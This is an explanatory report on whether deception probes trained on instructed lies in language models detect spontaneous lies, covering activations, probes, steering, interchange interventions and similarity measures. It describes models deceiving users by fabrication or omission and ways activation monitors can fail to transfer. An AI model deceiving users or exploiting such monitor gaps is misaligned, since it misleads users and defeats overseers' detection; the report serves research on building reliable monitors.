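# What overlapping activations can and cannot show about a model treating two things as the same

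## Activations, directions and the claim that two things are the same

A deception probe is a small classifier that takes in a language model's internal activity and scores how likely it is that the model is deceiving its user. Building one requires examples of the model deceiving and of it being honest, and the easy way to get deceptive examples is to instruct the model to lie. But a probe used as a monitor has to detect lies the model tells without being instructed to. Relying on it is safe only if the two kinds of lying are alike inside the model in the respect that the probe depends on.

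Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta. In every test case, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's first message) set out a scenario and a true fact, and the user asked a question related to that fact. In the instructed cases, the system prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario supplied a motive but no such instruction. As an invented example, suppose the model plays a used-car salesman who knows the car's gearbox is failing, and a buyer asks about the car's condition. The instructed version adds an order to hide the fault, while the spontaneous version adds only that the salesman works on commission. The model might fabricate, by saying the gearbox is fine, or omit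 the fault, by saying only that the tyres are nearly new.

The labels in the two sets don't mean quite the same thing either. Luikham labeled an instructed response as deceptive if the prompt had ordered deception, but had a second language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, judge the spontaneous responses by their content.

A monitor built on instructed lies could fail once deployed. If every deceptive example includes an order to lie and no honest example does, a classifier that detects the order will look perfect in testing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that several published lie detectors learned from data with this flaw. In some of that data, the honest and dishonest examples differed only in the system prompt.

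Companies already run monitors of this general kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google uses on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because the model computes its internal activity anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. The main difficulty was again a gap between two situations, since the training prompts were short and the prompts in use were long.

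### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. It then uses the list that comes out at the end to calculate a probability for each token that might come next.

An *activation* is the list of numbers the network computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, a close relative of Luikham's model, the list has 8192 entries (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*).

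A layer does not overwrite the list that reaches it. It computes something from the list and adds the result on. For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ does roughly this:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h$ is the running total, called the token's *residual stream*. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ comes from a block that works on this token's list alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, set out this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that the components share. Interpretability researchers usually take their measurements there because whatever an early layer computes can reach a later layer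 only through these totals.

There is therefore no single activation for "the model while it lies". An answer of a hundred tokens in a fifty-layer model yields five thousand activations, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Luikham used the last token of the prompt and, separately, the tokens of the response, each at a range of layers. Ying and colleagues tested their probes on activations averaged over the tokens of the response. The choice matters because the model has not written anything yet at the last token of the prompt, so if that activation is related to lying, it is related to a lie the model has yet to tell.

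### Why a property can appear as a direction

A list of 8192 numbers fixes a point in a space of 8192 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A *direction* is a line through that space. The weighted sum $d \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ lies along a direction $d$. We compute it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

There is a fairly good reason to expect properties of a text to show up along directions. Suppose some component adds the same vector $d$ to the residual stream whenever the text is in French. Activations on French text are then shifted by $d$, and any later component can detect French with a weighted sum, which is the operation neural networks perform most. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives a version of this argument. Networks are largely built out of such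 operations, so they can manipulate a feature with little distortion if it lies along a direction. Directions are therefore convenient for a network, but a given network may not use them for a given property.

The general idea is called the *linear representation hypothesis*, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for it in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The strong form, that every feature a network uses has its own direction, has clear counterexamples. Models seem to represent the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak form, which says only that some features have directions. But the result can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black stones from white, but almost perfectly at telling "my stone" from "your stone". Lee and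 colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, feature definition and dataset. "The deception direction" is therefore always shorthand for the direction found with one dataset, at one layer, over certain tokens, in one model.

The word "linear" also has more than one meaning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three: a simple probe can read the concept from the activations, adding a vector along the concept's direction changes what the model writes, and activations are sums of such directions. A probe might be able to read a concept along a direction even if adding a vector along it doesn't change what the model writes.

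### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest method is the *difference of means*. Collect activations from deceptive responses and from honest ones, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

With two numbers per activation instead of 8192, the honest average might be (1, 2) and the deceptive average (4, 3). Then $v$ = (3, 1). The honest average scores 3·1 + 1·2 = 5 along $v$, and the deceptive average scores 15. A new activation at (3, 2) scores 11, which is slightly closer to the deceptive average's score.

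Researchers still have to decide which examples go in which group. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) grouped arguments by whether the model had labelled them valid, even when the label was incorrect, because the aim was to capture how the model classifies them.

A *linear probe* also scores an activation with a weighted sum, but it learns the weights from labelled examples. The usual recipe is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability,

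$$p(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. For use as a monitor, the developer picks a threshold, and a score above it raises the alarm. Kramár and colleagues' basic linear probe takes the weighted sum at every token of the input and averages.

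The difference of means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same dataset, for a reason that *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains. Suppose a model writes truth along (1, 0), adding +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. It also writes an unrelated property, such as the formality of the sentence, along (1, 1), in amounts that vary from sentence to sentence. Formality averages out across the true and the false statements, so the difference of means is (2, 0), the direction along which the model writes truth. This direction is a mediocre classifier because formality also changes the first number. The weights (1, −1) cancel formality and classify every statement correctly, so logistic regression will approach those weights, which are 45 degrees from the difference of means. The difference of means therefore recovers the direction along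 which the model writes the property, while the probe finds the best direction for reading it given the other variation in the data. When probes trained in two situations differ, the cause may be that this other variation differs, even if the model writes the property along the same direction in both.

### Scoring a probe

The standard measure of a probe is its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive responses scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three honest responses scores of 6, 3 and 2. The deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

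An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. Flipping the sign of every score in the example lowers the AUROC to 1/9. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats this in medical testing as an analyst's mistake: the software has been told that high readings mean disease when low ones do, and changing the setting fixes it. That fix isn't available to someone testing whether a probe from one situation works in another, because they would need labels from the new situation to know that the probe needs flipping.

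AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor's alarm threshold will work in deployment. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 5, which catches two of the three lies above and raises one false alarm. If every score in deployment is ten points lower, the AUROC is still 0.89, but the alarm never goes off.

### Four ways to compare two contexts

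In this report, instructed lying and unprompted lying are two *contexts*, meaning two kinds of situation in which researchers can measure the same property. Researchers can use four main kinds of evidence to judge whether a model treats the two contexts alike.

A similarity score compares the activity itself. For two directions, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For two sets of activations, measures include representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether the same pairs of items lie close together or far apart in each set.

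In a probe transfer, the researcher trains a probe in one context and tests it, unchanged, in the other. For example, the researcher might train a probe on instructed lies, test it on spontaneous ones, and compare its performance with that of a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

Steering transfer does the same with an intervention. To change a model's behaviour, researchers add a *steering vector* to its activations as it writes. This vector is often a difference of means. Luikham took such vectors from each context and tested them in the other, adding them to see whether the model deceived more and subtracting them to see whether it deceived less.

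An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the activation on one input, the base, with the corresponding part from another, the source; *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal definition. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and saved the activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapping in the saved activations one at a time. If a swap moved the model's output from "false" towards "true", the output depended on something in that activation. To compare instructed with unprompted lying, one would take the source from one and the base from the other.

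Unlike similarity scores and probes, steering and swapping change a model's activations while it runs, so they can provide evidence about what an activation does as well as what an observer can read from it.

### One model in two contexts

Many of the similarity measures were developed for a different problem, comparing two separate systems. RSA comes from neuroscience. It describes a brain region by a table of the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. Because the table doesn't refer to particular neurons, researchers can compare tables between people and between species, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment, a relative of RSA, to study questions such as whether networks trained from different random initial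 weights end up with similar representations.

Two such networks share no coordinates, so the 300th number in one has no particular relation to the 300th number in the other. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that researchers often avoid the problem of matching coordinates by comparing tables of distances.

This problem doesn't arise within a single model. The 300th number at layer 35 is the same coordinate whether the model is lying on instruction or unprompted, and the same later layers take it as input with the same weights. The cosine between two directions is therefore meaningful, and the distance-based measures' insensitivity to rotation, which is their great strength across models, becomes something of a liability. Suppose the honest and deceptive activations had exactly the same arrangement in both contexts, but rotated in the second so that the deception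 direction was at right angles to the original. RSA on ordinary distances would give a perfect score. But if a later component took a weighted sum along the original direction, that sum would be the same, on average, for honest and deceptive activations in the second context.

Overlap between contexts in one model is thus a narrower question than similarity between models, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret it. On truthfulness, Ying and colleagues describe how some researchers point to probes that transfer between topics and infer a general truth direction, while others point to probes that don't and infer several distinct notions of truth. The disagreement arises partly because "the same" can have weaker or stronger meanings. It might mean only that an observer can read deception from the activations in both contexts or, more strongly, that the two internal states are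 functionally equivalent, so that either could replace the other in the model's later computation. Someone who trains a monitor on lies that a model was instructed to tell needs to know which of these meanings the monitor relies on, and which of them a cosine similarity, a transferred probe, a transferred steering vector or a swapped activation can support.

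## What it means for a model to treat two things as the same

"The model treats instructed and unprompted lying as the same" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to collect evidence for a weaker meaning and then assert a stronger one.

The weakest is *shared information*: an observer can read the property from the activations in both contexts, perhaps with a different probe in each. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, measures this with mutual information,

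$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $Z$ is the label (deceptive or honest), $h$ is the activation and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half the responses are deceptive, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about deception. The trouble is that this claim comes almost free. Activations preserve most of what was in the input, as Harding notes, so a flexible enough probe can recover nearly anything about the text, whether or not the model does anything with it.

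*Shared direction* is the claim that the model encodes the property along the same direction, or a similar one, in both contexts. The claim has to be about directions that researchers find in each context separately, because a probe trained on a mixture of the two contexts could do well on each even if the two encodings had nothing in common. Suppose the two directions, $d_A$ and $d_B$, have length 1 and lie at right angles. Their sum still separates lies from honest answers in both contexts, because $(d_A + d_B) \cdot d_A = 1$, and likewise for $d_B$.

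*Shared effect* means the same intervention changes behaviour in the same way in both contexts. For example, adding the same vector might make the model deceive more in both.

The strongest claim is that the two things share a *variable*, meaning that the model sets one internal quantity in both contexts and later layers use it in both. For example, a single number might rise whenever the model is about to mislead someone, and the model's later choice of words might depend on that number.

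The claims are ordered by how much they reveal about the model's workings, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. An effect can transfer between contexts whose directions are at right angles, as an example below shows.

### Functional equivalence

Behind the idea of a shared variable is the idea that two internal states can do the same job. Let $F(x, c)$ be everything the rest of the model computes when the activation at some chosen layer and token is $x$ and the rest of the input is $c$. Two states $x$ and $y$ are *functionally equivalent*, over a range of inputs $C$ and a set of downstream uses $U$, if

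$$u(F(x,c)) = u(F(y,c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in C \text{ and } u \in U.$$

A use $u$ is any feature of the later computation that we care about, such as whether the answer is false, which words it contains, or what some later layer adds to the residual stream.

Real states will rarely pass this test perfectly, so equivalence comes in degrees. If a researcher swaps one state for another in 100 conversations, the answer might stay false in 90 of them but keep its exact wording in only 20. The states would then be 90% interchangeable for keeping the answer false and 20% interchangeable for keeping its wording. Both figures may drop if the researcher adds conversations in another language.

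Whether two states count as equivalent depends heavily on which uses $U$ includes. If the only use is "produces some text", almost any two states are equivalent, and if $U$ includes every detail of the later computation, almost none are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows formally that functional similarity becomes a stricter requirement as the task becomes finer-grained, up to the limiting task of reconstructing the whole input.

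Whole activations are usually the wrong things to compare. A lie about a gearbox and a lie about a bank balance need different words, so the activations behind them can't be interchangeable in their effect on wording. Some part of them could still be interchangeable. A shared variable is a part whose values can be transferred between contexts while the rest of the activation stays unchanged.

### Three networks with identical activations

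A toy example shows how far the four claims can come apart. Let each activation have just three coordinates, $(g, a, b)$. An honest answer gives $(0,0,0)$ in both contexts. A lie gives $(1,1,0)$ in context A, say instructed lying, and $(1,0,1)$ in context B, unprompted lying. The cosine between the two lying directions is

$$\frac{1\cdot1 + 1\cdot0 + 0\cdot1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5,$$

and all of the overlap comes from $g$.

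Three networks could produce exactly these activations and differ only in what their later layers do. Without intervention, all three would behave identically. Network 1 lies when $g$ is positive. Network 2 lies when $a+b$ is positive. Network 3 lies when $a$ is positive in context A and when $b$ is positive in context B.

| Test | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the lying directions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
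| AUROC in B of a probe from A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add (1,1,0) to an honest state in B | lies | lies | stays honest |
| Copy only g from a lie in A into an honest state in B | lies | stays honest | stays honest |
| Set g to 0 in a lying state | turns honest | still lies | still lies |

The probe from A scores activations along $(1,1,0)$. It gives every lie in B a score of 1 and every honest answer 0, so it ranks them perfectly whatever the later layers do. Adding $(1,1,0)$ to an honest state in B turns $g$ and $a$ on and leaves $b$ at 0. This is enough to change the output of networks 1 and 2, but not of network 3, where only $b$ matters in context B.

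Network 2 can mislead because both the probe and the steering vector transfer, but only the probe's transfer depends on the overlap. The overlap lies in $g$, which network 2 does not use. If $g$ is removed from the activations, the lying directions become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their cosine falls to 0 and the probe from A does no better than chance, but steering still transfers perfectly.

In network 2, $a+b$ qualifies as a shared variable, even though copying $g$ suggests that there isn't one. It is 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers in both contexts, and the later layers depend on it in both. Moving the honest B state to $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ copies the value of $a+b$ from a lie in A, and network 2 then lies. A failed copy therefore rules out only the quantity that the researcher copied. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes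 a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed. No group of neurons corresponded to "the objects in this pair match", but rotating the activation space revealed a variable that did.

Network 3 may look like cheating, since a single model has the same later weights in both contexts. Fixed weights can do it, though, if information about the context reaches them from elsewhere, such as earlier tokens. Let $p_A$ be 1 in context A and 0 in B, let $p_B$ be the reverse, and let the network lie whenever

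$$\text{ReLU}(a + p_A - 1) + \text{ReLU}(b + p_B - 1) > 0,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In context B the term containing $a$ stays at 0 unless $a$ exceeds 1, so the steering vector has no effect.

Brains also seem to carry information that they don't use for the task at hand. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses an experiment in which macaques watched moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether they should report the main colour or the main direction of motion with an eye movement. Activity in the prefrontal cortex carried both kinds of information during both tasks, but only the cued kind drove the choice. A probe for colour would therefore have worked during the motion task, even though colour had little or no effect on the monkey's choice.

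Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) give a more general result in *Not all solutions are created equal*, for small linear networks that compute $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, with hidden activations $W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the outputs. They used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations into the shape of an elephant. They did much the same to a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, without changing its predicted label for any training image. Conversely, changing only the later weights can alter a network's function while its hidden activations stay fixed, which is how the three toy networks differ.

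The elephant example probably overstates the problem for ordinary trained networks. Braun and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, resistance to random noise in the weights favours solutions whose hidden activations reflect the task and contain nothing unused. Networks 2 and 3 would lose $g$ if they had to resist such noise. But in a language model, $g$ might survive because it serves some other purpose, such as setting the tone of a reply.

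*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' findings because the two papers use "functional" in different senses. In the *Bridging* paper, it refers to the information that activations preserve for a task, which is identical across the three toy networks. Braun and colleagues use it for what a network computes from its activations, which is the sense needed for a claim about how a model *treats* two things.

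### What would make it a concept of deception?

Everything said so far holds whether or not any of these quantities is about deception. Philosophers distinguish a state's *content*, which is what the state is about, from the *vehicle* that carries it, such as a pattern of activations.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the disjunction problem, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's classic objection to the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. If only causes mattered, we would have no grounds for saying that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and is never mistaken. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between two sets of activations can't solve this problem,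 because it shows only that the two sets have a similar arrangement.

The usual remedy is to consider how the system uses the state. *Conceptual role* theories hold that a state has its content because of its functional role in the system. Shea ties content to the tasks that evolution, learning or design has shaped a system to perform. In Egan's summary of Shea's view, a state represents something if it has an exploitable relation, such as a correlation, to relevant features of the environment, and if processing the state according to an algorithm is crucial to the task.

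Shea counts two occurrences as the same representation if their properties ensure that the system processes them in the same way. The letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish, so the same vehicle can belong to different representations depending on the language in use. By this standard, $(1,1,0)$ in network 3 also belongs to different representations in different contexts, since it produces a lie in context A and an honest answer in context B.

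Harding applies ideas of this kind to language models, and proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information to perform its task. And it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Each criterion comes with a test:

- For information, train a probe and see whether it succeeds on new examples.
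- For use, edit the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give the same readings as before. Performance should get worse in a way that makes sense for that property.
- For misrepresentation, find an input on which the model fails, edit the activation so that probes read the correct value, and see whether the output improves.

Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that supports this explanation.

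Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, disputes some of these criteria. He objects to tying representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and it would be odd to say they have a separate map for each trip. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour related to the feature in general, and that the state play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He drops misrepresentation as a requirement, partly because someone who reads an accurate map upside down will fail as reliably as someone who reads it the right way up will succeed.

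If instructed and unprompted lying are different tasks, a researcher could show that a model meets Harding's criteria in each and still not know whether it meets them by the same means. In network 3, for example, coordinate $a$ carries information about lying and affects the answer in context A, and $b$ does the same in context B. If "same concept" means only "same content", network 3 could have one concept of deception with two vehicles and no shared variable, much as "seven" and "7" are two ways to write one number. By Shea's standard, which requires the same processing, $a$ and $b$ are different representations.

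In another respect, "same concept" requires more than a shared variable, because the content has to be deception in particular. Transferring an activation state does not guarantee that its content transfers too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes injecting activation states from one model into another. The second model's text contained enough of a trace to identify which question the state had come from, but it often didn't answer that question. Instead, it was only loosely related material from the same general area, such as mathematics or animal anatomy.

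In network 1, $g$ makes the model lie, so $g$ can hardly misrepresent whether the model is lying. Shea distinguishes *directive* content, which directs a system to bring something about, from *descriptive* content, which is supposed to match how things are, and $g$ is more like the first. Harding's third criterion fits descriptive states best, and Yetman restricts his account to them. A researcher who finds "the deception variable" may have found an internal instruction to say something false, or a record that what the model is saying is false, and these needn't be the same quantity.

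### Three hard cases

Suppose two properties always occur together, as falsehood and an order to deceive do in a dataset of instructed lies. A variable that is on for every lie could then represent either property, which is Fodor's problem again. Harding suggests running the interventions on inputs that have only one of the properties, and accepts that if there are no such inputs, it may be genuinely indeterminate which one the model represents. The shared-variable claim is less vulnerable to this problem than the concept claim, because whether the variable is shared doesn't depend on what we call it. But interchangeability on inputs that have both properties is not evidence of interchangeability on inputs that have only one.

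Geiger and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child fails when arrows replace the faces, we should conclude that the child's internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. Similarly, if a variable for "deception" works for fabricated facts but fails for omissions, we should conclude that it represents deception only within a limited domain.

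In another kind of case, two circuits read one variable. Suppose $g$ feeds one circuit that selects a false answer and another that makes the tone more confident, and the second is active only in unprompted lying. The contexts share the variable $g$, but its values are interchangeable between them only for the truth of the answer, not for its tone. It is harder to say whether the two circuits share a concept, and Shea has examples that point both ways. A firefly's flash indicates a receptive female to a potential mate and a small nutritious insect to a predator. This one signal has two contents because its two audiences rely on different correlations. But people seem to register the number of dots they see and the number of tones they hear in a common part of the brain, and different responses can depend on it. Shea counts that as a single representation of number, since a common register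 explains how people can compare dots with tones. For $g$, the answer would depend on whether both circuits rely on its correlation with deception or one relies on its correlation with something else.

The reverse case is two variables that produce the same output. Network 2 lies when $a+b$ is positive, and another network could lie when *either* $a$ or $b$ is positive. The two agree on every activation that arises naturally in the example, and adding $(1,1,0)$ to an honest state in B makes both lie. But subtracting it from a lie in B gives $(0,-1,1)$, where the sum is 0 and $b$ is still 1, so network 2 becomes honest while the either-or network still lies. A steering vector can thus transfer when researchers add it and fail to transfer when they subtract it, which is a good reason to try both, as Luikham did. However, $a=-1$ never occurs in normal operation. If the range of inputs excludes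 such states, the networks' behavior within that range can't show whether we have one variable or two.

If two separate computations lead a model to write the same false word, they will also share a variable by the final layer. Only the next-token probabilities are left to compute there, so both computations will include some quantity that raises that word's probability. Finding a shared variable at that layer shows little more than that the model is about to write the same word. The finding is much more interesting at a layer where the model hasn't yet computed which word to write, so anyone who reports a shared variable should name the layer.

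A contrived definition can also make a network appear to have a shared variable. Suppose a quantity $q$ equals $a$ in context A and $b$ in context B. In network 3, $q$ is on exactly when the network lies, and setting it changes the answer in both contexts, so $q$ appears to be a shared variable. Geiger and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this trick. If researchers can redescribe a network's activations without limits, then under fairly mild conditions, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for it. They accept calling this implementation, but argue that contrived redescriptions are poor guides to how the network will behave on new inputs. When comparing contexts, a sensible safeguard is to require a single definition of the variable that doesn't refer to the context, such as a fixed weighted sum.

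### The objection that "same concept" has no exact answer

Philosophers haven't agreed on a test for whether two states involve the same concept, and a sceptic could conclude that there is no fact about it. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) lists rival ingredients in current theories, including informational relations, functional role, downstream use and structural correspondence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats as an open question whether content depends on a vector's relation to inputs, to behaviour, to training examples or to other internal states.

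The objection is clearer in toy network 3, where $g$ is on exactly when the network lies but no later layer responds to it. If content depends on what a state correlates with, $g$ represents lying, but if it depends on use, $g$ represents nothing. We already know everything about network 3, so no further experiment could show which is right.

That seems right, and it is a good reason to be wary of "the same concept of deception" as a research finding. But it doesn't affect the four claims. In network 3, both contexts share information about lying, and their directions partly overlap, with a cosine of 0.5. The steering vector from A has no effect in B, and no fixed weighted sum of the coordinates controls lying in both. A philosopher who thinks $g$ represents lying and one who thinks it represents nothing would get the same results from all of these tests, though they might still disagree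 about whether 0.5 is a lot or whether 90% interchangeability is enough.

Practical decisions also mostly depend on the narrower claims. A developer who trains a monitor on instructed lies needs the probe's direction and threshold to work on unprompted lies too. The monitor would work in network 3 even though that network has no shared variable. A developer who hopes to prevent lying by editing activations needs a shared effect, and in network 3 the edit from context A would fail. If calling the variable a "concept" adds anything, it is probably the prediction that the variable will do the same job in kinds of lying nobody has examined yet, which researchers can test one context at a time.

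## Similarity scores between activations

A similarity score is the cheapest evidence that two contexts overlap inside a model. It needs only recorded activations and a little arithmetic, with no classifier to train and no intervention on the model. The simplest score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers,

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$, the square root of $x\cdot x$. Because of the division, the score ignores how large each list is overall. But within a list, big coordinates count for more than small ones, and a coordinate can be big without having anything to do with the behaviour in question.

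The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99, and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. If the first coordinate is large for all English text and the model lies whenever the second is positive, then one of these activations leads to a lie and the other to an honest answer, despite the high cosine. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Because subtracting a constant can change the score this much, it should be interpreted carefully.

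### Comparing arrangements instead of positions

RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare how a set of items is arranged in each context. Let $x_i$ be the activation for item $i$ in context A and $y_i$ the activation for the matching item in context B. RSA takes every pair of items, measures the distance between them in each context, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\big).$$

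Linear CKA first subtracts the average activation from each set. It then makes a table of the dot products between items in each context and takes the cosine between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(y_i\cdot y_j)^2}}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The second form is the usual one. $X$ and $Y$ have one row per item, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

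Each score ignores some changes to the activations and responds to others:

| Change made in one context only | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of directions | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every activation by 2 | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Add the same vector to every activation | changes | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Rotate all the activations | changes | changes | ignores | ignores |
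| Stretch one coordinate | changes | changes | changes | changes |

The "directions" column applies to differences of means, where a constant added to both groups cancels. The RSA column is for ordinary distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that what RSA ignores depends on how the researcher measures the dissimilarity of two items. If the researcher uses one minus the correlation between their activations, a common alternative, a rotation can change the score.

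Rotation doesn't change RSA or CKA, so two contexts can get a perfect score even if they share no direction. For example, four items could sit at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) in context A, and at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) in context B. Every distance is the same in both contexts, so RSA is 1. After centring, the positions along the occupied axis are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares sum to 5. All three norms in the CKA formula are therefore 5, so CKA is 25/(5·5) = 1. But the direction of increase is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, with a cosine of 0. A probe trained in A scores activations by their first coordinate, which is 0 for every item in B, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

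The zero cosine is also compatible with the model treating the two contexts the same or differently. If a later layer adds the two coordinates, it gets 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both contexts. If it takes only the first coordinate, it gets the same value for every item in B. All the scores are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the later layer's weights.

RSA and CKA also require paired items. Researchers comparing two networks can give both the same inputs, but two contexts contain different inputs by definition. For deception, they might pair each instructed lie with an unprompted lie about the same fact, such as the failing gearbox. Topic alone could then produce a high score, since activations for lies about cars will probably be close together within each context. Researchers can test for this by repeating the comparison with instructed lies in one context and honest answers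 to the same questions in the other. If the score is just as high, the original score mostly reflected topic.

### How similar are unrelated activations?

Unrelated activations can have a high cosine. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate both text and images with the same weights. In the middle layers of one of them, UniAR, two random activations of the same modality (both text or both image) have a cosine of about 0.75, and a text activation and an image activation have a cosine of 0.65. Activations in this model share a large common component, like the 10 in the example above. A cosine of 0.75 between instructed and unprompted lies in such a model would therefore be about the same as the cosine between two random sentences.

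Zeng and colleagues therefore scaled the activations to the same length and subtracted the overall mean before comparing them. After these adjustments, the average happy sentence was over ten times as far from the average happy image as the average sad image was. Judged by position, happiness in images and happiness in text are barely related.

Comparing directions gives a different result. The direction for each of eight concepts was the difference between its two poles, such as happy minus sad, computed once from text and once from images. For happy and sad, the cosine between the text and image directions was 0.47. For five of the eight concepts it was between 0.14 and 0.60, while for size, distance and left versus right it was around zero. Text and images seem to occupy separate regions whose internal layouts partly match. Raw similarity can therefore mislead, because it can be high due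 to a component that all inputs share, or low between two contexts in which a property has much the same direction.

A cosine between two directions also needs a baseline. In a space of $D$ dimensions, the cosines between random directions average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, about 0.011 for the 8192 entries of Llama-3.3-70B's activations. Zeng and colleagues treat cosines within ±0.03 as chance, and most of theirs are far outside that band. But unrelated directions can be outside it too, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the difference between any two groups of texts tends to lean towards those. A better baseline is the cosine with directions for unrelated properties, such as formality or length, taken from the same activations. Some researchers also weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations.

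An overlap can be statistically significant and still be small. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.47 means 22% and 0.14 means 2%. In 8192 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 would be very strong evidence of some overlap when compared with the random baseline, but that overlap would be only 0.25%.

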